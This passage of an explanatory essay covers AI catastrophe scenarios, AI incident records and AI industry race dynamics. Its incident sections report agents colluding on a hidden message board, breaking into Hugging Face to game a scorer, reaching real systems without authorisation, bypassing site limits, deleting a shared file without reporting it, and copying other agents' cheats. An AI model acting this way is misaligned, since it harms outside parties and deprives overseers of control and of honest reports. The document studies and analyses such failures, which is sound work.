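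At first this works, and people get richer. When a measure goes wrong, for instance because the police have begun to discourage complaints, people notice and improve it. As the systems grow more complex, people can no longer find the faults by reasoning, so they use more machine learning, which also pursues something measurable. Eventually, when investors try to influence the world with their profits, their AI advisers manipulate them into believing that they are doing so. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", because there may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily.

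In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people could not simply go back after delegating all their work to AI systems. He compared the systems to 100 billion new employees who, together, would be much more powerful than humanity. If they count as people, almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose going back.

Early in this story, different people could change what happens, because they can still see what is wrong with a measure and correct it. Later, a more conscientious police chief would have no better information than her predecessor. But the story is only partly structural. Christiano presented it as one of the most important problems that would arise if researchers failed to make AI systems try to do what people intend. In the story they have failed, and competition makes the failure harder to correct.

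### The production web

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, put competition at the centre of his 2021 forum post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to continue no matter who carries out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. The group still arrives even if different people lead at different times. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member not to come.

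Critch's main story begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. It works so well that companies let it manage their staff, and companies that don't begin to fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing can trade faster with one another than with companies run by people, and they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so regulators can't show that customers are being harmed. By the time people realise that the companies are not serving them, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies keep producing and use up resources that people need but machines don't, including farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

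Critch then retells the story with the actors in different roles. In the second version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In the third, governments and banks keep up for longer. Banks automate themselves to handle the faster trade, and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies and grow rich, and stricter countries either follow them or fall behind. All three versions end the same way. Critch compares competitive pressure to a control loop, like a thermostat. If one company is slow to automate, another takes its business, and the economy returns to its course.

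The replacement test therefore shows that changing the chief executive would not help, because a new one who kept human managers would lose customers to companies that did not. By the incentive test, a binding agreement would help, because every company could then keep its human managers without losing by it. Critch recommends working on both the AI systems and the competition. Developers could give every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside, and governments or industries could reduce the pressure to produce to a level that people can tolerate.

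### If each system served its owner

Christiano disputed the story in the comments under Critch's post. He argued that a company that truly served its shareholders would also automate everything, trade at full speed and reinvest most of its profits, but would sooner or later spend the proceeds on what the shareholders wanted, including breathable air. If its automated chief executive saw a catastrophe coming, it would tell the board and help the board negotiate with other companies to avoid it. Christiano could not see at what point the owners lost out, unless the systems had never really been serving them.

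Critch answered that the boards would have stopped asking. At first, an automated chief executive meets its board regularly and accepts corrections. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to hold fewer. It may warn the board that it will then follow their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none can make them. Critch considered the systems fairly well aligned, since each does what its board asked. Christiano thought they were plainly misaligned. He saw a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while moving further from what they want as a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

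Part of this disagreement is about the word "aligned", which Christiano treated as a yes-or-no matter and Critch as a matter of degree. Critch worried that small shortfalls add up. For example, a system that gets each decision right with a probability of 0.9999 has practically no chance of getting a million in a row right.

They also disagreed about how much it costs a company to go on serving people. Christiano thought the cost was tiny. He estimated that if everyone else saves 99% of their income and one person saves 95%, her share of the world's wealth will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, the loss is smaller, at about 31%. Critch thought that coordinating would be costly and that companies interested only in growth would gain an early advantage.

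The pressure on a company to drop its board meetings depends on how much they slow its growth. If a company that keeps its meetings grows by 9% a year while a rival that started at the same size grows by 10%, it will be 76% as big as the rival after 30 years. Its owners might well accept that. If the meetings hold its growth to 5%, it will be only 25% as big, and the board will be under much more pressure to drop them. Nobody knows which figure is closer. It depends on how much faster AI systems work than the people checking them, and on whether other AI systems can do some of the checking.

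Carl Shulman, who also writes on the future of AI, thought governments would intervene to prevent an AI disaster. A few states control most of the world's economic and military power, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries over threats much smaller than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn leaders if they were about to die along with everyone else, and the leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement. Shulman concluded that AI systems that genuinely tried to help their users and didn't lie to them would remove most of the risk. He thought the United States and China might still cause a global disaster by knowingly taking enormous risks, but that they probably wouldn't.

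Another commenter described how a war might still begin. Generals see AI systems outperform people at many tasks and wrongly assume that the systems are also good at making threats. The systems honestly recommend a policy of automatic retaliation, and a crisis triggers it before anyone can intervene. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would delegate so completely to systems so bad at forecasting the danger. The commenter was less sure, because leaders under competitive pressure might skip the checks that would reveal this weakness.

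Rohin Shah thought that both the production web and a similar story by Christiano needed two failures at once, with people failing to coordinate and AI systems failing to do what their owners intend. He thought neither story would be very plausible if either failure were removed or made much less severe. As with the Uber crash, Critch can therefore point to better cooperation as the remedy and Christiano to better-aligned AI, and both can be right.

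A later experiment suggests that serving the owner may not protect anyone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulated an AI assistant that helped one user while a bystander shared the same space. The assistant reduced the bystander's ability to act in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated environments, depending on the conditions, although nobody had designed it to do harm. Similarly, a manager's scheduling assistant might keep booking the best meeting rooms and leave others with nowhere to meet. More capable assistants were not always worse, and the results depended heavily on the objective the researchers gave them. The simulations were simple, and they don't answer Christiano's question, which was about owners. But most people may own very little of the AI that does the world's work, which would put them in a position more like the bystander's.

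### How people could lose the economy, culture and the state

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend Critch's argument from companies to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, choose what to buy and go on strike, and partly, less visibly, because these systems can't run without people. If AI does most of the work, both kinds of influence weaken, even if each AI system does what it is told and none seeks power.

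Companies make coffee because people can pay for it, and people can pay for it mainly because somebody needs their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the output of the United States, and Kulveit and colleagues estimate that workers have received around 60% of output for over a century. If AI systems replace workers, most people will lose their main source of income, and companies will have less reason to make what those people want. This may begin before AI can do the work, if people and employers stop investing in skills that they expect it to make worthless.

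Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people still live well, perhaps on a state income, but have little say in how the economy develops. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities even though the economy is growing quickly.

Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as ideas and customs that spread from person to person and compete for followers. Many harmful ideologies have spread, but an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens if AI systems can also create ideas and pass them on. They give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Companies trained later models on text that included news stories and posts about Sydney, and users found that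 a few lines of instructions could make other companies' models imitate it. The harm was small, but the character spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

States have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments need their citizens less and so can act more independently of them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in a similar position. Even dictators have had to worry that soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated police and weapons would remove that worry. Citizens might still vote, while AI systems drafted and applied laws too complicated for voters or politicians to understand.

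Kulveit and colleagues think each of these three systems could restrain the others, as when the state protects people from the economy, but could equally well make them worse. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politicians and public opinion, which lets them replace more workers. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it solves the problem of lost wages, but citizens then depend on the state for their living and the state no longer needs their taxes.

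Policy myopia usually means that governments deal with conspicuous small problems and neglect serious ones that few people notice. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) treats it as the main institutional mechanism by which people would gradually lose power once AGI exists, and not only as misplaced attention. It argues that each time AI systems bypass human decision-makers, institutions lose some of their ability to exercise judgement, until people no longer have the expertise or standing to contest what the systems decide.

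None of these steps requires an incompetent or malicious person. A minister who refused to automate her department would leave it slower and more expensive than its counterparts abroad, and voters might replace her. People have the most power to change course while companies and states still need their work and taxes, because they can withhold them. But the reason to do so may also be least obvious then. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete against other people working with AI before they compete against AI working alone, so many people would still be benefiting from AI.

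*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence over where civilisation is going and have no realistic way of ever getting it back. Handing a decision to a machine is not in itself a loss of control. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights meets neither condition while its council can still switch the system off or replace it.

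### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the most direct criticism of these gradual scenarios in *Why do we need social singularity?*. The paper examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička objects that in both accounts all the feedback makes matters worse, and people look on as society moves towards catastrophe. Neither account includes negative feedback that would slow or reverse the process, such as protests, strikes, new laws or political movements.

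Jedlička thinks history makes this unlikely. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier generations did. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and people who have lost work or freedom to it. He also expects the process to differ between countries. The European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy might each slow it in ways that the United States would not.

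People may also react to what they expect. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which the expectation of extremely powerful AI changes society enough to redirect AI's development. A forecast of disempowerment could then prove wrong because people believed it and acted on it.

The objection is a good reason to expect resistance, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. His paper lists mechanisms without estimating how strong they are. Kulveit and colleagues had already answered part of the objection in 2025. They argue that AI would weaken the means of resistance, because strikes matter less when employers don't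 need workers, and protests matter less when the police are automated. That answer works better for the later stages of their scenario than for the earlier stages, when workers and voters would still have most of their present power.

### What each scenario has to assume

| Scenario | About AI | About people | When it could still be prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless release | Hides its aims from tests and becomes able to resist shutdown | A developer misreads a warning | Before release, with a better test |
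| Seizure of power | Obeys the plotters and can replace or defeat those who would resist | A few people want power, and nobody stops them | Before anyone has sole control of the strongest systems |
| Measurable goals | Pursues what people can measure, at the expense of what they want | They notice too late, or cannot afford to slow down | While people can still see what is wrong with a measure |
| Production web | Runs companies without people and drifts from what the owners want | Boards and governments cannot agree to slow down | While boards still hold their meetings |
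| Gradual disempowerment | Does almost every job better or more cheaply than people | Institutions neglect those they no longer need, and resistance fails | While companies and states still depend on people |

The scenarios differ in what they assume about alignment. The careless release causes disaster only if alignment fails, but plotters seizing power need AI that does what they want. In the production web, alignment fails slowly, and gradual disempowerment could happen even if every system followed its instructions. Better alignment would therefore help a great deal against a careless release, but could increase the danger of a seizure of power.

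The scenarios also differ in how much has to go wrong. In the careless release, one company's mistake on a single day could cause disaster if the system were powerful enough. The structural scenarios involve no unusually bad decision, but the same pressures would have to persist for years, in many countries, despite efforts to stop them.

In the 2021 discussion, Critch gave at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world. By 2024, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result. These are one researcher's judgements, and Shulman, who thought that honest AI advisers would remove most of the risk, would presumably divide it differently.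 We also can't use these estimates to compare folly with malice, since a takeover by a single power could begin with either.

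## What kinds of failure lie behind the AI incidents seen so far?

No AI system has yet caused a disaster on the scale of those scenarios, but users and companies have reported thousands of smaller failures. The usual classifications record who or what caused the harm and whether it was deliberate, but not the pressures on the people involved.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathers 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and frameworks. It codes each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether it arises before or after the AI is put into use, and whether it is intentional. A risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing some goal, and unintentional if it is unexpected. In the repository's first version, in 2024, 35% of risks were intentional, 37% were unintentional, and the rest were described without making the intention clear. These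 shares measure how often writers have described each kind of risk, not how often it happens.

Under this coding, the coach manager who cannot read a brake report is a human who causes harm unintentionally. The manager with four cheaper rivals would probably get the same code, since she didn't expect this crash either. A coder who thought she did expect it would class her with the insurance fraudster. Her rivals would not appear in the code either way, although a law binding all of them would probably have saved her passengers.

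Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme simplifies, because many risks come from human decisions and AI behaviour together. They put 21% of the coded risks in an "other" category, for cases where the cause was ambiguous or combined the two. Competition appears only in their second classification, which sorts risks by the type of harm. It is listed there alongside privacy leaks and fraud, though a race between developers might cause both. Leaving competition out of the causes is understandable, because coders can usually tell from a short description whether a person or a machine acted, but not what would have happened under different incentives.

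Collections of actual incidents have the same gap. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 complaints about AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An AI classifier labelled 17% of the complaints as involving destructive actions and 3% as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and the labels describe what the agent did but not why its developer released it in that state. Finding out why requires a close investigation of a single incident.

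### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and out of contact with one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for earning a good score in a way the developers did not intend.

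Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone, so this was misalignment rather than misuse. That leaves open whether the people responsible were careless, whether the company had bad practices, or whether competition had pushed it into those practices.

#### Human error

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders who handled it didn't know about the message board or what it implied. They had the known security holes closed and the affected system rebuilt. The tests then resumed, and within days the agents had a new message board.

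OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

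A more insistent person on the team that saw the first signs might have prevented all this. But anyone of ordinary competence who replaced the leaders in July would have lacked the same information they did, much as NASA's top officials had not heard the engineers' objections to launching *Challenger*. OpenAI's account doesn't explain why the warning wasn't passed on, so we can't tell whether anyone was negligent.

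#### Company practice

The evidence against OpenAI's practices is much stronger. The company already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for misbehaviour. It used this monitor on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitor it had in July may not have done as well, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight during the investigation.

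OpenAI also ran the models without the instructions and filters that its customers' versions have. When it later repeated ExploitGym tests with the set-up and instructions used in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into computer systems fell, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. Such safeguards can hold a model back, so a company testing what it can do has a good reason to leave them off. That reason doesn't apply to the monitor, because software that watches a model and alerts people when it misbehaves need not lower the model's score on legitimate work.

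The choice of tasks made matters worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Some were impossible, which METR attributes to an honest mistake by ExploitGym's designers. OpenAI gave some agents an unusually large allowance for reasoning and no safe way to give up. Its training had also rewarded some similar cheating earlier.

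By late August OpenAI had begun to require monitoring for all such tests of its most capable models. It was also writing clearer rules about when staff must pass on a concern and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI did not need its rivals' agreement for any of this, so better managers could probably have done much of it before July. But the incident had made caution easier to justify, as the crash in Tempe had for Uber.

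#### Pressure on the whole industry

Neither report establishes that OpenAI left the monitor off to keep up with a competitor. But OpenAI says its safety work since July has come at significant cost and has delayed its research, and a company with close rivals has more reason to avoid both. Competitive pressure is therefore a plausible contributor, though it is no better established here than in the Uber case.

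An outside investigation might have settled the question, but METR's remit did not include OpenAI's own investigation or planned remedies. METR's report is mainly about how the agents behaved, so almost everything known about who missed what at OpenAI comes from OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. It says the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

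That candour reveals a structural problem, since any investigator who needs an invitation has a reason to be tactful, however honest she is. The NTSB, by contrast, did not need Uber's permission to investigate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated more deeply.

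### One company's failure, or everyone's?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack as one company's failure. Similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and he thinks every frontier AI company should act as if this one had happened to it. The essay is mainly a case for slowing down, but he also warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom.

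His own company's incidents support the first claim better than the second. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

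This looks like ordinary human error, which a competent person on either side could have caught by checking the connection. But Anthropic's practices let it go unnoticed. The earliest incident was in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, while assembling old transcripts to share with METR.

The incident hardest to blame on competition happened at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models took unauthorised action on the internet during the institute's own tests. The institute sells no models and has no commercial rivals, yet it had much the same kind of failure. Axios suggests that the models' hacking ability had caught leading researchers off guard. If so, competent replacements at all three organisations might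 have made similar mistakes, because they would have had the same outdated idea of what the models could do. That would be a structural cause, since structure includes the information people have, but it would have existed even without competition.

By October the companies had plenty of warning. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) nevertheless reported further incidents, which it grouped into four kinds:

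- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the earlier four.

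*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This precaution makes the tests a poorer guide to how a model will behave on the live web. Anthropic took it without waiting for its rivals, so whatever pressure it was under, it still had room for this much caution.

### Why some models cheat far more than others

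If competition left companies no choice, rivals in the same race would probably produce models that misbehave about equally often. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security testing company Gray Swan, lets us check this. One of its tests puts agents through 25 scenarios of ordinary tasks and counts the runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

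| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between 0.8% and 50.9% is much too large to be chance, and it is evidence against the idea that competition forces every developer to release models that cheat at the higher rate.

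Google's results don't fit an explanation based on company character, such as OpenAI being careful and xAI careless. Google's best and worst models are 55 percentage points apart, nearly as far as the best and worst in the whole table, yet they came out within a few months of each other. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (Doshi and Popa, 2026) announced the worse one on 2 September, and Gray Swan's report on the better one is dated 18 November. A company's character is unlikely to change that much in eleven weeks. The models belong to different generations, and newer models may cheat less. Anthropic's rate also fell, from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5.

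Choices could still explain much of the difference, since people at each company decide how to train a model and whether it is ready to release. But we can't tell from the figures whether a developer knew how to reduce cheating and didn't bother, or had not yet worked out how. To apply the replacement test, we would have to know whether OpenAI's engineers, with Google's budget and deadlines, would have made Gemini 3.8 Flash behave better.

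OpenAI's record is also puzzling. Four months after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it released the model with the lowest rate of cheating in the table. This suggests that a company can improve quickly while its rivals keep racing, but the comparison is difficult because the July agents were different models, working on much harder tasks without the usual safeguards.

#### How much depends on the test

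The instructions in a test also affect how often a model cheats. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Stricter instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under them. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five leading models cheated on hacking tasks in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, and that most would not admit it when asked.

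AI agents can also start cheating because they see other agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

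These results resemble Milgram's, in which the same kind of people obeyed far more in one version of the experiment than in another. They also help explain the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI found that agents adopted goals from one another. Some agents declined to join, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". A developer that tests its agents only one at a time could honestly report a low rate of cheating and still be unprepared for what they do in a group.

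### A case of malice

Unlike these incidents, covert influence operations need a villain, because somebody has to decide to deceive the public. OpenAI has banned accounts tied to Russian and Iranian operations. In such an operation, a government's propagandists might set up a sham research centre abroad, use a chatbot to forge documents that they pass off as leaks, and hire local staff who believe the research is genuine.

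Here the AI does what its users ask, and the harm comes from what they want. Honest people in the propagandists' position would not forge the documents, so by the replacement test this is an individual failure. Even so, removing the individuals may not achieve much, because the government could replace any propagandist who refused, and people who lose their accounts with one AI company can try another. The local staff may be competent and well-meaning, but they are helping to carry out a plan that was malicious from the start.

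## Are AI companies trapped in a race, or do they choose it?

Competition may have contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody has shown that it did. Leaders of frontier AI companies often say that they would like to develop AI more slowly but can't unless their rivals do too. That larger claim is also unproven. If they are right, the companies are in a trap. They may instead be racing by choice, because their leaders want profit, power or glory. Or developers may sincerely think that the danger is small or that their own product is safer than a rival's would be.

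Any of these explanations could fit the coach manager with four cheaper rivals. If she is trapped, she will welcome a law that makes all five companies check their brakes weekly. If she mainly likes the money, she will oppose the law or lobby for a version that costs her rivals more. If she believes that monthly checks are safe, she will think the law is pointless, but a few crashes should change her mind. The predictions for an AI company are as follows.

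| Explanation | Offered a limit that binds everyone | Given a long lead | As evidence of danger grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap | Accepts it, even at some cost | Slows down | Asks for limits, but slows only a little alone |
| Choice | Resists it, or turns it against rivals | Keeps going | Changes its words more than its conduct |
| Disagreement | Sees no need for it | Keeps going | Slows down, alone if necessary |

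### Calls for a slower pace

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* adds that Anthropic thought a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic's call was genuine. He had read Amodei's essays and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

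A month later, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories feared that AI would soon automate AI research and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" this process. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

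The signatories include senior figures such as Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which is what people trapped in a race would say. But the signatories asked only for the means to slow down, and someone could sign while wanting her own company to continue at full speed. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to start designing these tools without waiting for the government.

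The appeals grew more urgent in September. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, report that on 6 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and within 24 hours leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him.

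Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. He writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. If that assurance would be enough for both to slow down, their situation is closer to a stag hunt.

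On 30 November the leaders appealed again. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a second essay, in which Amodei proposed legislation, and a memo in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI sought shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact to keep humans in control. There had been no new laws in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

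These appeals would be hard to explain if the leaders thought the danger was trivial. They are weaker evidence that the companies are trapped, because a company that wanted to race could safely ask for limits it didn't expect to get. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed out that technology companies have long said one thing and paid their lobbyists to do the opposite. Still, the appeals had a financial cost, since AI stocks fell in the week after the September endorsements, when both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public.

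### How strong is the pressure?

Researchers outside the companies also think competition discourages caution. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer that risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor if it delays a release for more testing. Countries may face a similar choice if they think others are not taking precautions.

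Bengio and colleagues list pressure from rivals among the market failures that make AI hard to manage, along with a problem that doesn't depend on competition. Much of the harm from AI falls on outsiders, such as the victims of faked intimate images, and is often difficult to trace to a developer's decisions, so the company may never pay for it.

Suppose that releasing a model a month early earns a company $1 billion but adds a 0.1% chance of an accident that costs the world $5 trillion. The expected harm is $5 billion. If the company is worth $500 billion and can lose no more than that, its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion, so it gains by releasing early even if it has no competitors. The company could afford to wait, so it isn't trapped, but it has an incentive to release early because other people bear most of the risk.

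In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They placed competitive dynamics among the three most severe, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with cyberattacks and weapons. If companies and governments took no further precautions, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that racing would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate fell to about 7%, while five other risks stayed at 11% or 12%.

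The drop suggests that the experts think racing can be restrained more easily than some other dangers. The researchers acknowledge that it may also be partly because the rating started high and had more room to fall. We can't learn from the ratings why companies race, because the researchers defined competitive dynamics as rushing to develop and release AI "to maximize strategic or economic advantage", which a company would do whether it was ambitious or trapped.

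### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safeguards to levels of AI capability. The company committed to pausing development and release if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some of the stricter future ones into recommendations for the whole industry.

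Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective-action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the field's pace, and the more responsible ones would no longer be able to do safety research. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also justified the new policy by saying that the political climate had turned against regulation and that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a lengthy laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either. Anthropic also thought that one company might be unable to provide some of the stricter safeguards. A report by the research organisation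 RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave a different account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and he didn't believe that today's systems posed a high risk of catastrophe. His main reason for the change was design flaws in the old policy. Williams and Freund describe one such flaw, which is that a company has a reason not to admit that its model has reached a threshold if it may then have to pause. Karnofsky also feared that if Anthropic paused while the evidence was still ambiguous, people would think it was raising a false alarm.

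The official policy describes a trap, while the man who led the change gave reasons closer to honest disagreement. A cynic could add that keeping the pledge might have cost Anthropic a great deal of money. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive says it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Either someone who felt trapped or someone who simply wanted to win could say this.

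The old pledge was also weaker than many people had thought. In 2023 Anthropic had reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. A year later, the second version widened this exception to cover cases where a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but preferred that it do so openly rather than break them silently. Williams and Freund worried that the 11 other companies that had adopted similar policies after Anthropic's might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

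Anthropic replaced the pledge with promises that depend on its competitors and apply to models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all its close competitors can already make that case, it promises to delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still has a section of commitments related to competitors.

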